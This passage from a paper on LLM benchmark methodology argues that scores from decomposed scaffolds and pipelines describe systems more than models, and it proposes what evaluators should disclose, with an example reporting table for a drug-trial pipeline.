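This is right for claims about systems, and the evidence suggests they are also easier to support. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. The fit between a model and its scaffold counts as part of the performance when ranking systems, but as error when ranking models.

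The argument works only if the evaluator tests the system that people use. Results from a map-reduce pipeline written for an evaluation may be weak evidence about a commercial product that also splits up questions, as the gap between Gringras's own pipeline and the LangChain chain suggests. Liu and Han note that popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so even a sound claim applies only to the version tested.

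A pipeline's popularity doesn't help its score support a claim about the model. A developer choosing a model for a new product, or a regulator assessing what a model can do, needs to know which results will carry over to other scaffolds. If the pipeline in one product removes a weakness, its score is little evidence of how the model will perform in another product, which may not remove it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose two ways to make comparisons between models valid. An evaluator can run every model in the same disclosed scaffold, or vary the scaffold deliberately and report how much the scores and rankings change. The first takes fewer runs, but its ranking holds only for that scaffold. Using the same scaffold also isn't enough by itself. Every model on ComtradeBench ran in the same scaffold, and the scores still measured the fixed code. The shared scaffold has to leave the model the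 work that the benchmark is meant to test.

Running several scaffolds has a similar weakness. If none of them gives the workers the passage, their scores could agree closely without measuring reading. Agreement between scaffolds supports a claim about a model only when at least some of the calls contain the whole task.

### What to report

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want evaluators to disclose how a scaffold builds the model's context, handles its tool calls and checks its output. Descriptions of decomposed pipelines need more detail, because two pipelines with the same model and tools can give their workers different parts of an item. A short entry for each benchmark could cover the main details. The example entry uses the drug-trial pipeline and an invented direct score.

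| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The calls | One decomposer, two workers and one reducer, all using the same model |
| What each call sees | The decomposer sees the whole item. Each worker sees a sub-question and the drug's name. The reducer sees both answers, the question and the options, but not the trial |
| Who decides what | The model splits the question and chooses the option. The software supplies the drug's name. No call works out which results apply to patients over 65 |
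| The direct score | 92% with direct prompting and 50% with the pipeline, on the same items |
| The intended claim | How often this pipeline picks the right option on questions of this kind, not how well the model reads trial reports |

Both scores should be reported with a repeat run, since readers can't otherwise tell a small difference from chance. The entry should include the full prompts and code, because a summary such as "the workers answer sub-questions" would hide the fact that the passage is missing.

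Without the direct score, a reader cannot tell how much the pipeline raised or lowered the score, and measuring it takes only one call per item. It is still the easiest result to leave out, particularly when the pipeline does better, and a developer may reasonably regard it as irrelevant to a product that never uses direct prompting.

The evaluator should write down the intended claim before running anything, because a claim written afterwards is easy to fit to whatever the pipeline measured.
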